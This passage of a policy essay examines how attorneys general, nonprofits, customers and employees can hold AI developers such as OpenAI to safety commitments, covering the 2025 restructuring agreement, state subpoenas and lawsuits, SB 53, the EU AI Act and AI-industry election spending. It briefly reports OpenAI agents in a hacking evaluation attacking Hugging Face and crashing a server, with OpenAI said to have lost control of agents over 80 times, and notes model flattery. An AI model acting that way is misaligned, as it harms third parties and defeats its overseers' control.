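The warning followed the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports that the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to make AI safe and that they would enforce this duty. The Florida investigation concerns advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave to the suspect in a university shooting. Neither the warning nor the investigation is about a broken promise to test a model. The lack of a licence to suspend would matter most for such a promise, because without one an official has to go to court to hold up a release.

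### Giving outsiders a seat at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees. Persuasion works best when the same officials deal with the same managers for years and can choose when to punish, but these conditions also make it easy to exchange favours. A government could rotate its officials or bind them with rigid rules, but it would then lose much of the trust that makes persuasion work.

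Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the long relationship between regulator and company but adding a public-interest group to it. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to bring a case. If a friendly official overlooked a breach, the group could expose the official or sue the company directly, so a company would gain little by winning over the regulator alone. They also wanted rival groups to compete for the role, so that a group that grew too close to the company could lose it.

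A group with these rights might leak trade secrets or block a compromise that would have made people safer. Competition for the seat would help remove a lazy group but might reward an extreme one, since a group can win supporters by refusing every deal. The group would also speak for people who never chose it, as the private judges of AI companies already do. These are good reasons to bind the group to secrecy and let a judge throw out weak cases, but less persuasive reasons to keep every outsider away from the negotiations, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI restructured.

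### Why OpenAI needed the states to agree

OpenAI began as a charity, so it could not simply turn itself into an ordinary company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

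In December 2024 OpenAI said it was considering moving its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh other interests alongside those of its shareholders. OpenAI's parent charity would own part of the company but no longer control it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, points out that the charity would have become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

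OpenAI was also short of time. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank could reduce its investment if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of 2025. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), $6.6 billion from an earlier funding round would become debt unless OpenAI converted. The attorneys general therefore did not need to win a lawsuit, because starting one could have been enough to prolong the dispute past the investors' deadline.

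Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024. On 6 December Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI to ask how it would transfer its assets and what they were worth, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). A few days later Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to stop the conversion. The nonprofit LatinoProsperity, the San Francisco Foundation and others also raised concerns in January 2025.

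In April more than 50 organisations, including foundations, trade unions and civic groups, went further. They petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the charity's assets and made OpenAI transfer that value to independent nonprofits, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. They put the value at up to $300 billion. California officials had set a precedent in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became ordinary companies and the officials made sure that charitable money went to new foundations. The head of one of those foundations signed the petition.

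In early May OpenAI changed its plan and said that the charity would keep control of the business, but it did not concede the legal argument. In a letter of 15 May, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and that many of the petition's claims would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The petitioners' coalition, in a statement by EyesOnOpenAI (2026), calls itself one of the driving forces. The petition is unlikely to have been the main cause, because both official inquiries began months before it and Musk was already suing to block the conversion. Still, it probably made it harder for Bonta to approve the original plan quietly.

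### What the groups asked for and what they got

California signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced similar terms the next day. The table compares them with the petition's two requests.

| Subject | What the groups asked for | What the states obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A halt until the state had valued and moved the assets | OpenAI restructured after a year of review |
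| Value | The attorney general calculates the full market value | Delaware hired a financial adviser, and California relied on information from OpenAI that the deal was fair to the charity |
| Ownership | Independent nonprofits receive that value | OpenAI's own foundation holds about 26 per cent of the company, then worth $130 billion |
| Safety | Not part of the two requests | A committee of the foundation can stop a release |

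The groups therefore lost on money and independence, but the public gained safety terms that the petition had not specifically requested. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When those directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

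Bonta also secured continuing oversight. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of California, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study the proposal.

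OpenAI cannot drop these terms on its own, as it could a voluntary commitment. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach and provides no arbitrator. If the state and OpenAI disagree, they must go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and 21 days is very little time to prepare a case. Only the state and OpenAI are parties, so none of the 50 groups can bring a claim. The two parties can also end the agreement together without asking anyone else.

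The terms give outside groups none of the rights that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The groups cannot see what OpenAI tells the state, attend the meetings or sue over a breach. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the foundation's independence from the company and received no answer (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

### Checking the terms from outside

Campaigners have tried to monitor the agreement anyway. In early September 2026, the advocacy group Encode and a legal nonprofit reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). They could confirm compliance with only five, and presumed it for another eight, mostly because they had seen no sign of a breach. They judged three potentially broken and one partly kept, could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping another, and thought it too early to judge the other two.

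The most important of the five confirmed commitments concerns the safety committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee evidently uses its power. Yet campaigners learned this from a private lawsuit about something else, and they still don't know which models the committee delayed or why.

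The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI has not revealed whether the safety committee heard about any of this before the attack. The campaigners say the directors may have broken their duty to consider only the mission, but a poor decision by employees is weak evidence that the directors put profit first. To show that they did, someone would need to see what they knew and discussed.

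The committee may also lack the staff to find out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. An agreement puts the foundation in charge of safety, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

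The terms also required a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. In *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), critics of the deal accept that the appointment met the requirement, though they suspect OpenAI made it for publicity after the attack. They also note that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board. Christiano can vote whatever the reason for his appointment, but he and the other foundation-only director cannot outvote those nine.

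The original petitioners have mostly continued to ask about money. In May 2026 they cited evidence from the Musk trial and asked Bonta to reopen the agreement, obtain an independent valuation of the charity's assets and check whether its board was free of conflicts. By then the foundation had pledged to give away at least $1 billion over a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That is about 0.5 per cent of its stake, which the September review valued at close to $200 billion, whereas an ordinary private foundation would have to pay out about 5 per cent.

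OpenAI and Bonta's office could easily remove much of the uncertainty. OpenAI could publish the date of each delay the committee ordered, with a one-sentence reason, and Bonta's office could publish the agenda of each quarterly meeting. Neither disclosure would expose a trade secret. One person chosen by the groups could also be allowed to attend those meetings under a duty of confidentiality, which would at least test whether an observer makes officials stricter.

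### Demands for documents in 2026

Forty-two state attorneys general served OpenAI with a joint subpoena on 12 June 2026, the largest official demand for information the company had received. Lyn (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the subpoena covers advertising, health data, the treatment of children and elderly people, and the tendency of OpenAI's models to flatter users. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. States that could not afford their own investigation can take part in a shared one.

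The subpoena mostly concerns harm to users, which is what people complain to officials about. A parent can recognise that a chatbot has hurt a child, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI would notice a missing safety test. After the Hugging Face attack, however, some officials began to ask how the company develops its models. In an August letter, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter.

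Alabama, which signed that letter, then made a demand that could discourage the employees it wanted to protect. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, one of the 16 requests in its subpoena asked OpenAI to identify every person who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. An engineer who had mentioned a worry to her manager, and had never meant to contact a government, would be named in an official investigation of her employer. Alabama could have asked for the warnings with the names removed and invited the employees who raised them to come forward.

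Florida has asked for the most drastic remedy. It was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June, and its attorney general later sought a temporary order to stop the company's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. No other state request comes as close to the outside testing that campaigners want.

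On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. The company now has to defend itself before many judges, who may disagree about what it did wrong. That is expensive for OpenAI and creates more chances for internal documents to become public, but campaigners who want one clear rule may have to wait longer.

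### California's complaint about missing answers

California's suit of 16 November also accuses OpenAI of leaving most of the state's earlier questions unanswered. Less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena, Bonta told the court that OpenAI had returned "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He pointed to the technical report and the independent report that OpenAI had published on the attack.

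No judge has tested either account. Seven weeks is a short time to answer a broad subpoena, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to have its lawyers read each page first. But a published report is no substitute for answers about incidents it does not cover. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks, and the state says it has received few details about them.

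The dispute shows how much a power to demand documents depends on the courts. When a company answers slowly, the state must either wait or sue, and here it sued. The state did obtain the count of 80 incidents, which no customer could have demanded.

The suit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. Neither of the suit's claims depends on the 2025 agreement, although Bonta could argue that the attack tested the agreement's safety duties. He may find the state's unfair competition law easier to use because it carries penalties, which the agreement lacks.

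Those penalties could be tiny or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every Californian whom OpenAI had misled about safety, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

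The Federal Trade Commission also has an inquiry into AI developers. The Commission can compel companies to produce documents but generally keeps them confidential, so campaigners may learn nothing from the inquiry unless it leads to a case or a settlement.

Outsiders cannot start any of these actions, but they can send complaints and evidence. An employee with good records could make a large difference. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports.

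### What California's AI laws let outsiders do

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than eleven minutes of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year.

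Members of the public can also report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but they cannot sue for a penalty, which is why the Midas Project could only complain about OpenAI and wait. Employees responsible for managing serious risks have stronger rights. The law protects them if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and they can sue if their employer retaliates.

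Because the developer writes the framework, it can respond to the law by promising less. Not For Private Gain compares OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework with the document OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The older framework provides for outsiders to evaluate models and test safeguards, but in the newer document OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. A customer who wants outside testing should therefore ask for it in a contract rather than assume the statute guarantees it.

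As introduced in 2025, SB 813, a second California proposal, would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The state could withdraw approval from a certifier that did a poor job.

Giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits could attract those that would never sign a contract that required a deposit. A nonprofit with enough expertise could apply to become a certifier, a more substantial role than sending in complaints. But developers would choose their certifiers, and a certifier that wanted their business could lower its standards. An injured person would also have a harder time in court, even if the certifier had made a mistake. The bargain would be fairer if a developer lost its protection whenever it had withheld information from the certifier, and if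 outsiders could challenge a certificate before an accident.

### Audits in Illinois and enforcement in Europe

Illinois has passed an audit law. An auditor can check whether a developer did the safety work it described. How much this helps outsiders depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether anyone outside the company and the state can read the conclusions. A customer cannot order an official audit just because it suspects a breach, but it can refuse to renew its contract until the developer shows it the auditor's findings. A developer that has already been audited would find it hard to deny that an audit exists.

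The European Union has a more complete set of escalating sanctions than any American state. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale in Europe or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

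Some outsiders have a formal way to start this process. A company that builds products on another developer's model can file a complaint with the Commission's AI Office, and an official panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. Employees can also report breaches to it. Other people can complain to national authorities, though these mostly supervise finished AI products and leave the underlying models to the Commission. None of them can force the Commission to act, but a software company that suspects a breach can at least take its evidence to a regulator with the power to pull the model from the market. No American state gives it that option.

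### Federal bills after the midterm elections

In September a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Two federal bills from 2025 would give outsiders different roles. Senator Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill would let AI workers who suffered retaliation complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to court. Workers could start this process themselves. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced models to a government testing programme before deployment. This testing would do much of what the missing licence would do, but only officials could decide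 whether a model had failed.

The Democrats' new majorities may help bipartisan bills, but these will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump opposes slowing AI development, and in 2025 he signed an order intended to block state laws on AI safety. State attorneys general, who can use existing consumer laws, may therefore remain the officials whom most American campaigners can realistically hope to persuade.

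## How a dominant developer fights back and when outside pressure stops working

A state can demand documents from a developer, but a developer in a lawsuit can also demand them from its critics, who usually have far less money for lawyers. The developer can also hide a breach, divide its critics, or spend money on elections to block new laws. Many of these countermoves are ordinary business or lawful self-defence, so they are hard to forbid.

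### Keeping a breach out of sight

Secrecy is the easiest defence. OpenAI once used restrictive exit agreements and still limits whom Apollo may interview. It also dismissed three safety researchers, which, whatever the reason, reportedly left some of their colleagues afraid to talk to outsiders.

Business customers are in a similar position. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) examines every major developer's promise not to train models on these customers' data. Customers have almost no way to check this, because only the developer knows what went into the training. Checking may become even harder if models can learn directly from each conversation. A developer that broke the promise today would have to store the data until its next training run, which would leave something for an investigator to find. With direct learning, it would not need to keep a copy.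 The paper does not claim that any developer is breaking this promise.

Technology that protects people can also remove evidence. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give the example of end-to-end encryption, which hides messages even from the company that carries them, so the company has nothing readable to hand over when officials ask. Yew and Judge accept that the technology may still protect its users. But when a developer announces a new privacy measure, its customers should ask what evidence will disappear and whether an independent party could keep a copy.

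### Dividing the critics

A vague promise makes it harder for critics to agree that the developer broke it. In its business terms, OpenAI promises not to use customers' content "to develop or improve the Services", but Dinneen and Vagle point out that the terms do not explain what this covers. If OpenAI used a bank's documents to build a private test for its models, the bank might call this a breach, and OpenAI might answer that an internal test is not one of its services.

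Developers can also usually change these terms on their own. Anthropic does not supply its Fable 5 model to organisations that require it to keep none of their data. Anthropic says it needs the data for safety work and does not train on it. That may well be true, but customers who wanted the model had to accept that Anthropic would keep some of their data.

If the critics do agree, the developer can offer some of them a separate deal. In the running example, twenty customers who threaten to leave would cost the developer an expected 90, against a gain of 60 from the breach. For the breach to be profitable, the developer has to win over at least seven of them in advance. The other thirteen would still cost it an expected 58.5, leaving only 1.5 to share among the seven, or about 0.2 each. If it wins over ten, it can afford to give them 15 in total, or 1.5 each. A few extra members therefore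 make a coalition much more expensive to split. But members who dread the cost of switching might accept 0.2, or even stay for nothing.

Grants can have a similar effect on nonprofits. A charity hoping for some of the $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation has pledged has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the foundation's governance has alarmed nonprofit leaders because its board largely overlaps with the company's. None of this shows that a grant has silenced anyone. Comparing what groups said about OpenAI before and after they received money would be better evidence.

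Hiring a critic is even harder to judge, because an expert who joins a developer may improve its safety work but can no longer check it from the outside.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI, the company sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. One was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was then its only employee. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to know every source of the group's funding and see all its documents about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said the group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. Its report on OpenAI drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance could have exposed those employees to the company.

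OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Musk was trying to damage the company for his own financial benefit and that it was defending itself. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. Kwon said that the other groups also seemed to oppose it and that Musk could in theory be backing them.

That is a fair reason to ask each group whether Musk had paid it, but OpenAI asked for much more. It wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, a bill Encode had worked on, which seem to have little bearing on a dispute with Musk. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, which had led the petition to California's attorney general, even though the foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

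The courts settled only part of this. In August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI sought. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by the end of the month a magistrate judge had blocked, at least temporarily, further inquiries into the $97.4 billion offer and any involvement by Meta. Field reports no ruling on whether the nonprofits had to comply. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, after the magistrate's decision.

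Answering a subpoena costs money, even if a court would narrow it. Encode, which has three employees, saved thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars because its lawyers worked for free. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted, but he says every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, at least one because of this dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

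The subpoenas did not silence these groups. Within months the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and Encode later helped review the company's promises to California. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's own mission alignment team, also criticized the subpoenas, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. But the persistence of the best-known critics is weak evidence that the tactic failed, because a small group that saw all this and decided to write about something else would leave no record of that choice.

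### When a rival pays for the criticism

OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. According to The Decoder, its lawyer Ann O'Leary told reporters that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". Musk owns a competitor, and Meta had urged California to stop the restructuring. Encode had also received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises, according to an article republished by MEXC. That connection is weak, because an adviser may have no say over grants. Encode denies that Musk funded it.

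Anthropic is a clearer example of a developer paying for advocacy that could constrain its rivals. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, a political network that wants stricter AI rules. Anthropic barred spending this money on elections, but Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Stricter rules would also bind Anthropic, so its support may be sincere, but they could hurt a competitor more.

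An accusation can be true even if a rival developer funds the group making it. For example, anyone can check whether OpenAI published a risk level for a model. The funding matters more when the group chooses which companies to accuse, because the group may overlook its donor's breaches. It can answer much of this criticism by testing every company that made the same promise. It could also name its donors or, if they fear retaliation, have an independent accountant confirm that none of its money came from a rival developer.

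### The lawsuit that outlasted an advertisers' group

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, or GARM, resembled the kind of customer coalition that might restrain an AI developer. Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit* explains that advertisers used it to bargain with online platforms for safety standards. Many of them stopped advertising on X, Musk's social network, reportedly because of how it handled hate speech.

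X sued in August 2024. It accused the World Federation of Advertisers (GARM's parent body) and several large companies of conspiring to withhold "billions of dollars" in advertising, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*. GARM closed soon afterwards.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit on 26 March 2026 because X had not shown any harm under federal competition law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). She dismissed it with prejudice, so X cannot bring the same claims again. But the ruling came about 19 months after X sued, too late to save GARM. Slow courts can thus help a powerful company in two ways. Critics who sue it wait years for a verdict, and critics it sues pay lawyers for years.

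A customer coalition should probably raise money for its legal defence before it announces a boycott. Each member could also write the agreed standard into its own purchasing rules. If a lawsuit then closed the coalition, its members would keep the standard but lose their means of acting together.

The ruling also gives future coalitions an argument. Boyle noted that X had not alleged that the boycott would help a competing social network corner the market, according to LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026). Hospitals that stopped buying from a developer over skipped tests could make the same point, though less easily if a rival laboratory had helped to organise them. Other courts do not have to follow Boyle's decision, but a court in the same district also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, according to JURIST's *US federal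 judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*. That dismissal was without prejudice, so Rumble could sue again.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

Political spending can weaken a penalty before it becomes law. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network supports light national rules that would override state laws. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it.

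The totals and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

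These totals are higher than the $79 million that *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports for all AI super PACs. That figure covers only House and Senate races, and Leading the Future also spent on state elections.

Leading the Future's success rate makes it look more effective than it was, because the network put much of its money into safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In the most expensive of these, Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

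The network had followed the cryptocurrency industry's model of building a large fund, punishing candidates who support regulation, and helping those who might oppose it. Its main target was Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. But his supporters outspent Leading the Future almost two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The race shows that a well-funded supporter of regulation can lose, but it is poor evidence that voters wanted less regulation.

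The November losses are equally hard to interpret because many of the defeated Republicans might have lost without the AI industry's involvement. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

Campaign spending does not guarantee a politician's loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Politicians may now fear voters more than they fear donors, since two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

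The network could still get what it wants. A bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a veto, so blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Some legislators may also have kept quiet after seeing what happened to Bores, which election results wouldn't show. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million. It intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It will face organised opposition, including the Guardrails Alliance, which spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates this year, both of whom lost.

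OpenAI's staff may have done as much as any opposing group to limit the political spending. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The employees succeeded without resigning, perhaps because they asked one executive to stop spending his own money rather than the company to delay a product.

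### Threatening to leave a state

A developer can also threaten to move to another state, much as medieval merchants threatened to take their trade to another city. Officials may worry about losing jobs and tax revenue even if the company never moves. California's agreement with OpenAI does not rule out a move and requires only 21 days' written notice.

A developer's threat to leave a state has limits. Some of its engineers might refuse to move, and a developer that moved its headquarters from California to Texas would probably still have to follow California's consumer laws when it sold to Californians. The threat should therefore work better against a tax or a state's supervision of a local charity than against a rule for every product sold in the state.

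### When twenty customers are no longer enough

Outside pressure can also weaken without any countermove by the developer, because the developer comes to need other people less. Under the earlier formula, G ≤ p·m·v·d/(1−d), if twenty parties have a 50 per cent chance of proving a breach, the developer expects to lose 90 by breaking its promise and gain only 60, so it keeps the promise.

Suppose automation halves each party's value to the developer, perhaps because the developer's own AI systems can do half the work of anyone who leaves. The expected loss then falls to 45, which is less than the developer gains from the breach.

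Now suppose that each party is still worth 1, but the developer expects an 11 per cent chance in each period that it will stop needing these parties. It should then multiply its discount factor of 0.9 by 0.89, which gives about 0.8. The expected loss falls to 40, and the developer again gains from the breach.

The table shows what could restore deterrence in each case. An independent bank would pay out the deposit one period after a proven breach. The developer would lose this money whether or not it still needed the parties, so the table discounts it at 0.9 in every row.

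| Situation | Expected loss | Fewest parties that deter | Chance of proof that twenty parties need | Deposit needed with twenty parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 14 | 34 per cent | None |
| Each party worth half | 45 | 27 | 67 per cent | 34 |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 40 | 30 | 75 per cent | 45 |
| Both changes | 20 | 60 | Even certainty is too little | 89 |

Better detection can therefore make up for either change, but not for both at once. A large enough deposit can make up for both.

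Pressure also stops working before the developer becomes independent. Suppose the developer knows it will need the twenty parties for exactly ten more periods. They can then threaten an expected loss of only 58.6, so it would profit from breaking its promise. They could still deter it if eleven periods were left.

All these calculations depend on what the developer expects, so managers who wrongly believed they would soon stop needing customers would be just as hard to deter, at least until they discovered their mistake.

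### Whether developers still need outsiders

Developers probably depend less on many of their employees now that AI systems do more of the work of building new ones. But the employees who objected to Brockman's donation evidently still mattered to OpenAI. Automation might also make the remaining experts more valuable for a while, if nobody else could supervise the systems that replaced their colleagues.

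Customers can lose leverage by becoming dependent on a developer. A hospital that builds its records system around one model may become more valuable to the developer, because it will tolerate higher prices, but it also becomes less able to leave. In the formula, v rises but m, the number of parties who would actually leave, falls. A developer could therefore have thousands of profitable customers and hardly any who could punish it by leaving.

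Dinneen and Vagle describe how a developer might eventually stop needing some customers. It could use what it learned from a software company's data to build a competing product, and might then be glad to lose that customer. They note that the most useful knowledge may be too informal to extract from prompts and files. They also think customers would be safer if several developers stayed close to the frontier or if open models nearly matched the best private ones. But AI models cost a great deal to build and little to run, so Dinneen and Vagle take seriously the possibility that a few developers will dominate the market.

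Developers still depend on outsiders for money. Investors have paid prices that only rapid growth can justify, so new customers are important. Anthropic has enough cash to pay its computing bills for a while, but it cannot go without revenue indefinitely. Developers also need somewhere to build, and Stan reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.

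The evidence is mixed, but developers as a group seem to need outside money more than ever, while individual customers and employees find it harder to use that need as leverage. If so, organised pressure is more likely to work now than after one developer has taken a clear lead and paid for its computers.

### What to secure before leverage fades

Outside parties have to secure anything that needs the developer's consent first, while the developer still wants something in return. That includes a deposit, an evaluator's right to publish, and a long notice period before the developer can end either. The notice period should be longer than it takes to build a model. Otherwise the developer could withdraw from the contract partway through building a model and skip that model's tests.

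Customers can also protect themselves without the developer's agreement by keeping a second supplier, storing their records in a form that another model can use, and limiting what data they share. These steps are fairly cheap before a customer such as a hospital rebuilds its systems around one model, and very expensive afterwards. They will lose much of their value if every other supplier falls far behind the dominant developer.

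Published evidence lasts, because a developer cannot take back a test result that others have already copied. Money in an independent bank is safe until the notice period ends. An evaluator's access is less secure, since a developer that no longer cared about its reputation could refuse to renew it. A promise backed only by a threat to leave will fail first.

A legal duty can still bind a developer that stops needing its customers and staff, if officials are willing to enforce it. But legislators have to pass the law while developers are still too weak or divided to block it, and its supporters then have to defend it. California's SB 53, for example, is already in force, but the national rules that Leading the Future wants could override it.
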